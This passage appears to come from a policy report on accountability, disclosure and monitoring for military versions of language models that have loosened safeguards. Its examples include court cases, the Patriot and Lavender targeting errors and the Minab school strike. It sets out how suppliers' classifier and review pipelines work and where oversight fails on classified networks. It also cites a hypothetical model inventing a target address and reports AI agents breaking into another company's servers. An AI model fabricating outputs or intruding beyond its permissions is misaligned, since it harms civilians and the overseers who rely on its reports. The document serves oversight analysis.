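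Responsibility becomes harder to divide when several companies work on one system. Anduril took over the Army's headset contract in April 2025. Microsoft had built the hardware, Anduril now supplies the software, and Skubisz-Gonzalez asks who would be responsible if the connection between the two failed in the field. With a military language model, one company may have trained the original model, another may have fine-tuned it and a third may run the platform. If the fine-tuning company never saw the original training data, it and the original developer may each have only part of the information needed to warn the government.

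### Harm in combat and the USS Vincennes

Even a victim who can show that someone was careless may lose a lawsuit if the harm happened in combat. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with a computerised air-defence system called Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the military also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

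Relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 sued the United States for operating the ship carelessly and the makers of its Aegis combat system for designing it badly. Weapons like this have many suppliers, and another suit over the same flight, *Nejad v. United States*, listed 12 defence contractors as defendants in U.S. District Court.

The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The judges thought courts could hear such a case. But the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for many kinds of wrongdoing, doesn't apply to "combatant activities" in time of war, and the judges held that an undeclared war counts. The exception applied whether or not the crew had been careless. The judges gave three reasons for it: fear of lawsuits might make troops hesitate in battle, it makes little sense to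 compensate only a few of war's many innocent victims, and few Americans would want to punish their own forces for defending themselves.

The Aegis makers won for a related reason. The judges held that neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs authorised force.

Families received money in other ways. One of the judges noted that the United States had paid the passengers' estates while stressing that it admitted no wrongdoing. Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice, a case that *U.S.S. Vincennes (CG 49) Shootdown of Iran Air Flight #655* (McCarthy, 1991) analysed. The two governments settled in 1996, with $61.8 million going to the families of the Iranians who died. Holding the state responsible produced compensation where private lawsuits had failed, but it took almost eight years and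 required a government willing to pursue the claim.

On this reasoning, relatives of the family in the bombed house could not sue the American government or the model's supplier in an American court. The conclusion is still secure for the government but less certain for the supplier since *Hencely*.

In 2016, a subcontractor's employee who was secretly working for the Taliban set off a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and leaving Winston Hencely, a soldier, with a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found the main contractor, Fluor, primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's lawsuit, ruling that it arose from combat. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three, holding that a war zone gives contractors no blanket protection when the government neither ordered nor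 authorised what they did. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor ... Are Not Preempted* (2026) explains that the decision also overturned broader protections in other appeals courts.

The effect on AI suppliers probably depends on who is hurt. The relatives of the bombed family could argue that nobody ordered the model to invent an address, just as nobody ordered Fluor to leave the bomber unsupervised. But the military itself decided to bomb, and courts may still accept the *Koohi* judges' view that suppliers owe no duty to the people under attack. A soldier would have a better case if he was hurt because the altered model told his patrol that a road was clear when the transcript mentioned an ambush. American law bars soldiers from suing the government over injuries in the course of service, but he could sue the supplier, which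 would have to show that the government had ordered the feature that misled him.

A supplier that defends itself by blaming the government would have to reveal what the government asked for. Justice Alito warned in his *Hencely* dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, and might demand sensitive documents and question commanders. The specification for an altered model may be secret, so the court may never see the evidence that would settle who was responsible.

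### Officials, company staff and indemnities

An official who approves an unlawful system can't always escape liability by citing orders. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that Captain Little, who had seized a Danish ship on orders from the secretary of the navy, had to pay the owner because the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed. Congress later reimbursed him. Today, when someone sues an official over carelessness at work, a statute usually makes the government the defendant instead. Because there is an exception for combat in suits against the government, the victim can be left with nobody to sue. The official can still face disciplinary action or criminal charges.

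Company staff could be personally sued or prosecuted if they knowingly helped with crimes. Koesters and Lemons point to *Al Shimari v. CACI*, a 2026 appeals court decision that lets foreign victims sue a contractor for conspiring with its military customer. They think lawyers could apply the same theory to AI targeting. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights, human rights groups told a court in March 2026 that the military's use of Claude exposed Anthropic, its executives and American officials to prosecution for war crimes. That was the advocates' argument, and a prosecutor would have to prove both the crime and what the executives knew.

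A columnist in The Nation (2026) suspected that Anthropic's limits on use were mainly an early defense against such claims, and predicted that the government would blame the company for any deaths. Such limits could help a supplier in court as evidence that it never agreed to the use in question. A supplier that drops them at the government's request gives up that evidence, so it needs to keep a record of the request.

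Days after the *Hencely* decision, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider how they handle risk and price their work. One option is to ask the government for an indemnity, a promise to cover the contractor's losses from lawsuits. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, allows indemnities for "unusually hazardous" risks, but the standard clause excludes wilful misconduct and bad faith by a company's senior managers.

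When a government indemnifies a supplier, a victim who wins a lawsuit is sure to be paid, but a victim who can't sue gets no help. The indemnity also weakens the supplier's reason to be careful. The government can limit this by refusing to cover harm from any danger that the supplier found in testing and didn't report.

### A record of who did what

Whoever is legally responsible, investigators need to know what happened. The ministry and the supplier should keep a short record for each altered model, completing it before anyone uses the model and adding to it whenever the model changes.

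| Entry | What it should contain | For the model that invented an address |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Name, office, date, reason and exact wording of the request | The intelligence directorate asked for summaries of calls that describe violence |
| Who altered | Company and responsible engineer, method, training data, and a hash of the model before and after | The supplier fine-tuned the model on 4,000 transcripts |
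| Who warned | Each known danger, the test behind it, and who received the warning | The supplier reported three invented addresses in 200 summaries |
| Who approved | Name, the risks accepted, and any conditions on use | An official required a check against the transcript before any strike |
| Who used | User, model version, request, answer, and what the user did next | The analyst forwarded the summary, and the commander ordered the strike |

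The request and the approval show whether the government chose the feature. The engineer's entry and the hash show whether the model matched the request, and the warning shows what the supplier disclosed. A court would need these facts under *Boyle*. The user's entry also shows investigators whether the analyst had the transcript and how long she spent on it.

A record can also shift blame onto junior staff if a ministry uses it to collect their signatures. Arkin's rule that a robot's operator must type his name before a mission carries the same risk. People should sign only for things they understood and could have refused. For example, an analyst can confirm that she compared a summary with the transcript, but she can't vouch for the model's fine-tuning. The ministry and the supplier should each keep a copy of the record, and nobody whose decisions appear in it should be able to change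 it alone.

From the entries in the table, investigators could see that the supplier had given a specific warning and that the official had responded with a sensible condition. They would then look for whoever let the strike go ahead without the check. If the commander's staff had dropped the check to save time, they would bear most of the responsibility, along with the commander if he knew. If the official had never passed the condition on, the official would be mainly responsible. If the warning entry were empty although the supplier had the test results, the supplier would lose its defence under *Boyle* and bear much of the blame.

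## Deciding what to disclose, and to whom

A record of who asked for, altered, approved and used a model helps only if the people who could act on it are allowed to read it. Officials can choose better by deciding separately what to disclose and to whom, though they tend to treat disclosure as a single choice between secrecy and publication. A ministry could disclose that an altered version exists, which constraints changed, how the model performed in tests, what staff use it for, and what has gone wrong. It could tell the public, the legislature, the courts, inspectors, outside evaluators with security clearances, or the operators who use the system.

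### What each group needs to know

A general announcement that the analyst's altered model exists lets the public object to it and gives an enemy very little information. A detailed announcement is riskier. If a ministry said it was using AI to summarise calls in one particular dialect, speakers of that dialect would be more careful on the phone. Legislators have to know about a system before they can fund or forbid it, and a leak that it exists would do little damage. A victim can't sue over a system she has never heard of, but confirming its existence in one lawsuit confirms it to everybody. Inspectors and cleared evaluators can't examine a system they don't know about, and the only argument against telling them is that every extra person might talk. Operators should also be told, as the two astronauts on Discovery were not, although a dishonest operator might then use a colleague's login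 to reach the less restricted version.

*Which constraints changed* is more sensitive. The public needs to know in general terms, because letting a model summarise calls about violence is a very different decision from letting it profile citizens. Publishing the exact wording, however, could help an enemy deceive the system, for instance by marking an ammunition store as a school. Legislators and inspectors still need that wording, because "fewer refusals" could describe either of those decisions, but a leak would do more harm. A court needs it to decide whether the supplier followed the government's specification, though the document containing it may be the most secret in the case. Evaluators can't design a test without it, but a supplier may reasonably object if an evaluator also works for a competitor. Operators need to know what the model will now do, although a dishonest operator could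 use the same list to work out what to ask for.

Publishing test results would let outsiders compare suppliers and notice when a model gets worse. But a list of the prompts that made a model fail shows people how to make it fail again, and a bare percentage can mislead, as the 98 per cent figure for military refusals did. The ministry could publish the number of trials and failures for each kind of test and keep the prompts secret. Legislators need the same figures and someone to explain them, because one alarming number could otherwise end a useful project. Courts need the results to tell whether the supplier gave a proper warning, but disclosing them in court gives suppliers another reason to run fewer tests. Inspectors and evaluators need the raw answers, even though these may contain secrets from real transcripts. Operators need short warnings, such as "the model invented an address in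 three out of 200 summaries", and only a few of them, because they will stop reading if they get 40.

A model's *uses* are the hardest information to publish. The public has a strong interest in knowing whether the armed forces use a model to choose targets or to watch their own citizens, and a ministry can disclose those purposes without naming a target. It can't publish details of a live operation, but legislative committees that oversee intelligence can hear about one in private, at some risk to the operation. A court can't rule on an agency's profiling of a city unless a resident can show that the agency profiled her, but the same proof would warn a spy living nearby. Inspectors can sample the logs, and evaluators need realistic requests for their tests, but both would then read innocent people's private calls. Operators seldom need to know what other units do with the model.

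After an *incident*, operators should hear about it first, because another analyst may be about to rely on the same faulty output. A hasty warning could make them abandon a model that works, but that mistake is easier to correct than a second bombing. Inspectors and evaluators need the incident file while the logs still exist, although outsiders can get in the way of an open investigation. Legislators need an account in time to stop the deployment, but an early one may be wrong. The victims' relatives have the strongest claim to the truth, in court or in a public report. Publishing a fault before it is repaired makes it easier to exploit, which justifies delaying publication but not withholding it permanently. Armed forces also argue that witnesses speak more frankly when no outsider will read their statements. The US Air Force made this argument in the case that still governs claims of military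 secrecy in American courts.

### The B-29 accident report

On 6 October 1948, an engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused because it said the plane had been on a secret mission, but it offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members about anything that wasn't classified. The trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, then asked to read the report himself. When the government refused that too, he treated the negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000.

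The Supreme Court reversed the award by six votes to three, without reading the report. Chief Justice Vinson (1953), in *United States v. Reynolds*, set out how the state secrets privilege works:

1. Only the government can claim it. The head of the department must do so formally, after considering the matter personally.
2. The judge decides from the circumstances whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets.
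3. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe.
4. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need is great enough to overcome the privilege. The judge should not insist on seeing the evidence, even alone.

Vinson thought the widows' need was weak because they could have questioned the crew. The widows later settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

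Albert Palya, one of the engineers, died when his daughter, Judith Palya Loether, was seven weeks old. In February 2000 she found a website that sold declassified accident reports and bought this one for $63, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*. She wanted to learn about her father's secret work, but the report contained almost nothing about it. Instead it described a series of mistakes. The Air Force had not installed heat shields that its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires, and the pilot had turned off the wrong engine.

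Fisher (2007) adds in *The State Secrets Privilege* that nobody had briefed the civilians on parachutes or emergency exits. The widows' lawyers had also asked in writing whether the government had prescribed any changes to stop the engines overheating. The government answered no, but the report shows that this was false.

### What the secrecy protected

Three of the families went back to court in 2003, arguing that the Air Force had lied to protect itself. The Supreme Court turned them away without explanation, so they started again in a lower court and lost. Their appeal depended largely on what "its" referred to in a statement by the secretary of the Air Force. The statement said that the plane carried confidential equipment and that disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be harmful. This was misleading if "its" meant the equipment, which the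 report barely mentioned, but true if "its" meant the plane, because the report described in detail what had gone wrong with the engines.

In *Herring v. United States*, Judge Aldisert (2005) found the second reading more natural, since a plane has a mission and a piece of equipment doesn't. The widows' own lawyers had read it that way in the 1950s. The families lost because they had to prove fraud on the court, which in their case required a statement with no truthful interpretation. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in 2006.

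In *Herring v. United States*, a brief opposing that appeal, Justice Department lawyers argued that the report did contain sensitive material. The report described the flight as an "electronics project", stated that the mission needed a plane able to drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet, and listed the remedies for the engine trouble. The trial court had accepted that such details could have helped an enemy, and that officials at the time could judge the danger better than anyone 50 years later. Fisher replies that newspapers had mentioned the secret equipment the day after the crash.

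Some of the secrecy was probably sincere. The Soviet Union had built its own copy of the B-29 from American planes that landed there during the war, so it might have been interested in the engine's faults. But this reason applies only to some technical passages. It doesn't explain the failure to brief the civilians or excuse the false answer about modifications, because the government could have declined to answer. The offer of the crew as witnesses was also less useful than it seemed, because a survivor could describe the fire but might well not know which maintenance orders the Air Force had ignored.

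Aldisert decided only that the secretary's claim could be read as truthful, which left open whether a judge could safely have read the report in private. Fisher describes a 1949 case in which a judge privately read the Navy's report on another crash, found no military secret in it, and gave it to the plaintiff.

The U.S. government claimed the state secrets privilege five times between 1953 and 1970 and 50 times between 1970 and 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times. The privilege stopped a suit by the families of 37 sailors killed on the frigate Stark against the companies responsible for the ship's anti-missile system. In 2003 it ended a suit by an engineer who said a contractor had submitted false test results for an anti-missile vehicle. It could also end a suit claiming that a supplier had falsified the tests of an altered language model.

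Under the first of Vinson's rules, the privilege belongs to the government, so a supplier can't waive it, even when the secret specification is its best defence.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026, The Intercept published part of a Pentagon contract document that listed what OpenAI had to deliver. The document, which belonged to a version of the contract called P00003, defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

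Whether OpenAI ever agreed to the definition is disputed. In its Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document containing the definition was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI said the document was an earlier draft whose wording it had rejected, and that it had never agreed to such language. A Pentagon official suggested there might be "wires crossing", promised a full account and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

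A clerical mistake is plausible, since government offices sometimes release the wrong file. OpenAI's denial is broad and specific, and a false denial would be risky for a company whose contract may become public. The Pentagon's denial is narrower, as its spokesman said only that the phrase isn't in any "active" contract. The Intercept isn't disinterested, because it is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case, but the document came from the government.

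The final agreement, dated 27 February, should settle the matter, but the government has redacted everything under the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models. A definition in a contract doesn't reveal targets or operations, so releasing it would do little harm. It would support both denials if it doesn't mention refusals, but if it does, the public has been misled about which constraints changed.

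The other released contracts have similar gaps. According to Biddle, the Pentagon redacted the descriptions of newly added deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Google and xAI documents have no section on oversight, though the government had not yet released the companies' contracts for classified networks, which may have one.

The contracts provide for much more openness between the parties. All four suppliers may receive briefings on military missions and threats, and they must brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and forecast the risks their products pose. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that this lets companies report on themselves, and she prefers independent assessments.

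Public spending records don't make up for missing disclosures. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* describes a $3.5 million contract for training staff to use OpenAI's platform. Hardly anyone noticed it, although it had paid OpenAI more than the $2 million the Pentagon had committed under the well-known $200 million deal. People needed an account on the government's procurement site to view the contract. A security researcher had also planted two false $1 payments to OpenAI in official databases. Even an accurate entry would give a price and a short description, but no information about refusals.

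### What suppliers have to publish

AI companies usually publish a system card with each major model, which describes its safety tests. These cards cover only the public version, as do the companies' published principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, applies to the general-access models, and the company says it also has some "models built for specialized uses that don't fully fit this constitution". The statement doesn't name those models or explain how they differ, so readers can't tell which constraints changed.

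California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. An altered military version might well count as substantially modified. But developers may redact material to protect national security, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an agency can probably remove the duty to publish by putting a secrecy clause in the contract. New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

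The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and to assess and report on serious risks from the most capable ones. The act exempts military use, so regulators would normally see only documents about the model as it was before a ministry changed it.

Government buyers can demand more information about an AI system than the public gets. Officials may ask suppliers about training, evaluations, safeguards and content moderation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a report on Pentagon guidance from October 2026. The guidance is meant to enforce the president's order against ideological bias, but the answers would also help show which safeguards a supplier had loosened. Under the White House memo behind the guidance, resellers may also have to disclose the filters, fine-tuning and hidden instructions they have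 added to another company's model, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

That is close to a complete list of the ways to loosen a model. But the memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there. The answers also go to a contracting officer, who may never pass them to the analyst, and an agency with the right to ask may not use it. When DefenseScoop asked how the Pentagon had vetted the four suppliers' models before the 2025 awards, the Department's AI office didn't fully answer.

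### What the government has to report

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The 2024 framework, since withdrawn, required them to keep a separate inventory of high-impact uses. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* describes the Biden administration's rules as inadequate from the start.

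Congress gets more information about weapons. The Department must tell the armed services committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. A separate provision covers waivers, but none of these requirements apply to the analyst's model. If an intelligence agency runs the model, the president has to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of the agency's activities. Officials decide how much detail that requires. A committee told only that "we use commercial AI to process intercepts" may not know to ask about refusals.

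The Pentagon's inspector general is the existing channel best suited to checking an altered model, because he can demand any record in the department without knowing in advance what to ask for. The defence secretary can stop an investigation that touches on war plans or intelligence, but must explain the decision to Congress. The office is less independent in practice than in law. In January 2025 the president dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

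If all of these fail, someone inside the project can speak up. US law protects a defence contractor's employee who tells an inspector general or a member of Congress about a breach of the law, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to public safety. If the information is classified, the employee has to use a channel cleared for it. For an "urgent concern" about intelligence work, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the committees received a complaint more than three weeks late. The acting director of national intelligence had held it back because Justice Department lawyers disagreed with his inspector general, who had found it credible and urgent.

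An engineer who discovers that a supplier hid the three invented addresses could use this route, but one who objects to the city project probably couldn't. If government lawyers consider the project lawful, his complaint looks like a difference of opinion about policy, which the definition of an urgent concern excludes. If he takes secret documents to a newspaper instead, he risks prison no matter how good his reasons are.

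Officials can also withhold rules that aren't classified. In June 2026 the president ordered agencies to agree a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which the government could have up to 30 days of exclusive access to powerful new models. In August a White House official said the framework was finished but refused to describe it. He said it was unclassified, but that didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit group, sued for the text in September. It argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. The group wants the procedures, participants and terms, but not the classified benchmarks that decide which models the framework covers. The same division would work for an altered military model, where the ministry could publish who approves a change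 and on what criteria while keeping the test prompts secret.

### A tiered scheme

The scheme below gives each group the information it needs to do its job. It uses existing institutions, though most of the duties it sets out would need new rules.

| Who | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Public | That an altered model exists, its supplier, the kinds of constraint changed, broad purposes, test totals and the number of serious incidents | Before first use if possible, then every year |
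| Operators | The exact change, known faults, and incidents that affect their work | Before first use, and the same day for a dangerous fault |
| Cleared evaluators | Both versions of the model, the specification, all test results and incident files | Before approval and after every change |
| Inspectors and oversight committees | All of the above, plus the contract, any waivers and a sample of the logs | Within 30 days, or at once after a death |
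| Courts | Whatever bears on the case, which a judge reads in private before ruling on secrecy | When someone sues or faces charges |

Anyone who withholds an item from its intended readers should have to record the reason and the date it expires. If the analyst's model contributes to the death of a family, the ministry might keep the fault secret until the supplier has repaired it, then publish an account without the transcript. This needn't take years. Protect Democracy points out that OpenAI published a 37-page report about six weeks after its AI agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI had invited, published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts the same day. A military incident would take longer to clear for release, but the example shows that outsiders can examine a serious failure quickly if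 they get the records.

A loosely written rule would allow the public tier to consist of phrases like "optimised for national security users", which don't tell people what the altered model does differently. A better rule would require each description to include one example of a request that the ordinary model refuses and the altered one answers. For the analyst's model, this could be an invented transcript about an attack on a barracks.

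Officials will also argue that harmless facts become dangerous in combination. Aldisert took this seriously, noting how hard it is to know which small details a Soviet spy would have valued. The argument is sometimes right, but it could justify withholding anything. A cleared person outside the project should therefore have to agree that the combination is dangerous before officials withhold the facts.

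Secret oversight can also leave the overseers unable to act. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he couldn't tell them what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the government was collecting Americans' phone records. Committees therefore need a way to force publication when they believe the government is keeping a policy secret that the public would reject. The Senate has a procedure for this, but it requires a full Senate vote if the president objects.

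The scheme works only if someone registers the altered model. A rule that no supplier gets paid until the model is registered would cover most purchases. It wouldn't cover an open-weight model that an agency downloads and alters itself, because there is no supplier to pay and no second copy of the record. Outsiders may then learn of the model only if one of the agency's own engineers reports it.

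## Monitoring use and withdrawing the system

Registration lets overseers know that an altered model exists, but someone still has to monitor how staff use it and be able to withdraw it if it goes wrong. The supplier does much of this work on a public service, but the government has to do most of it on a classified network.

### What the supplier can't see

Monitoring on a public service usually works like this, though the details differ between companies:

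1. A customer sends a request, and a classifier scores how likely it is to be harmful.
2. If the score is high, a filter blocks the request or the answer. If the score is middling, the software may let the request through and flag it.
3. Other software looks for patterns across many requests, because 20 innocent-looking questions can add up to one harmful project.
4. Staff read some of the flagged conversations, and may warn the customer or close the account.
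5. The supplier updates its filters for every customer.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's ordinary commercial model has safeguards that can detect some harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, so unless the Department of Defense reads them, no one will notice a pattern or question a user.

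The last step is the hardest to replace. A public supplier that catches one customer using a new trick can guard against the same trick from thousands of others. On a closed network, the supplier has fewer users to learn from, and the network's staff may not be allowed to describe the trick to the supplier. Ordinary faults are also harder to repair. If the analyst's model starts inventing addresses whenever callers speak a certain dialect, the supplier will find out only if someone with clearance reports it, such as one of the engineers that OpenAI's contract places with military users.

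### Who keeps the logs and who reads them

The unit that runs the network has to keep the logs, because requests never leave the network. An office outside the unit commander's chain of command should hold a second copy and choose which entries to review, since the commander may be the person under investigation. After a death, the inspector general or an equivalent official should investigate, with access to both copies.

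Reviewers can't read every request, so they need to know how likely a sample is to reveal misuse. Suppose they read 20 random requests a day out of the headquarters' 2,000, and one in 1,000 is a misuse. In a 30-day month they read 600 requests, and the chance that they find at least one misuse is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. After three months the chance is about 83 per cent, but by then staff have misused the model roughly 180 times.

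Random samples help reviewers estimate how common a problem is, but they can easily miss a rare one. Reviewers should also read every request that contributed to a strike, every search for the government's own citizens and every case in which a user overrode a refusal. They need the source material as well as the answer, because they can't tell an invented address from a real one without checking the transcript.

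### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly planes. On 22 March one shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

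The system has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies threats and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator stops it. The same software classifies targets in both modes, using features such as speed and flight path.

The computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The missile battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The plane didn't answer their electronic "friend or foe" signal, probably because its own equipment had failed. They couldn't easily compare the track with what other units saw, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They fired because they believed they were defending themselves.

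The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board criticised the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles because they were based on many such weapons from around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The crew had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed.

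In the Navy case, the computer showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, an officer then ordered the launchers to be made ready. This wasn't an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as it could.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that the friend-or-foe equipment worked badly, that the batteries had poor links to the rest of the air defences, and that the system ran largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries had so many opportunities, possibly millions, to mistake a friendly plane for a threat that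 even a tiny error rate could be fatal. The task force wanted operators to have more control.

Better monitoring between the two shootings might have saved White. The Tornado shootdown had already shown that the software could mistake a plane for a missile. Two days later, and nine days before White died, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

### Lavender and the 10 per cent error rate

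In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published *"Lavender"*, an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham about a system of the same name for finding human targets. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza told him that the system scored almost everyone there from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

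According to these officers, the army began relying on Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent correct. Officers often spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. In the first weeks of the war, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

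The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike. Both accounts describe a system that combined information about people, but they differ on whether officers treated its output as a list of targets. The logs that could settle this aren't public.

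If the officers are right, the expected number of mistakes is easy to calculate:

37,000 people × 0.10 = 3,700 people wrongly marked

The 10 per cent must be the share of *marked* people who weren't militants. If Lavender had wrongly marked 10 per cent of Gaza's more than two million residents, the list would have had over 200,000 names. The 3,700 is an estimate of how many people were wrongly listed, not how many were killed, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list.

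The figure is imprecise because it comes from a sample. If 30 names out of 300 were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. The officers also said that the length of the list depended on where the army set the threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores, so an error rate measured at the old threshold is probably too low for the longer list.

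At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending half an hour on each name would take 18,500 hours, about a year's work for ten people. The shorter check would also miss the most likely mistakes, because confirming that the target is male rules out a militant's wife carrying his phone, but not his brother or a man with the same name.

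Of 100 strikes on people whom Lavender had marked as junior militants, about ten would be aimed at the wrong person. The reported limits would have permitted 1,500 to 2,000 civilian deaths across all 100 strikes, though the actual number could be much lower. In the ten mistaken strikes, the commander would have weighed the expected civilian deaths against a military advantage that didn't exist.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

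US forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in a raid in January 2026. *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) mentions Claude's reported use in the operation. Claude's role isn't publicly established. Claude could have suggested a time for the raid or translated a document, and a reviewer would want to treat those uses very differently.

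There is more evidence about the war with Iran, which began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth ordered the Department to phase Claude out. Several news organisations, citing unnamed sources, have reported that the military used Claude in the war. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that its uses included "target identification", as Biddle notes.

Claude worked inside Palantir's Maven platform. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes it as ranking targets by importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports more cautiously that the software generated hundreds of coordinates, which helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.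 Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said people made the final decisions about what to attack.

If Claude did draft the legal justifications, the drafting needs closer monitoring than the ranking does, because a lawyer who reads a fluent argument for a strike may look less hard for reasons against it. A reviewer could check for this effect by comparing how often lawyers object to strikes with and without a draft.

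### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead vary. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises what officials told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's investigation. The school building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A wall separated it from the compound by 2016, and the school later had its own website. Satellite images showed a playground and separate entrances. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting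 database, which still listed the site as military.

Accounts differ about AI's part in the mistake. The officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed the rush to prepare so many targets. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told Semafor that they blamed humans for supplying stale data.

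These accounts are compatible, because Maven could have worked as its makers intended on a false record while the people using it assumed it would detect the error. No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself or that Claude suggested it.

The investigation shows how slowly a military may report on its own mistakes. By March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted by Michigan Public (2026). Egypt Independent reports that the findings reached Central Command in April. An official attributed the later delay to the need for more study of failures that went back years. On 19 May, Cooper said that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October, sources said that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold the report until after the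 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said that the investigation was still under way.

The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it. That deadline wouldn't help while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished, so one counted from the date of the strike would be better. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has already found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime.

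### Fewer people to look for civilians

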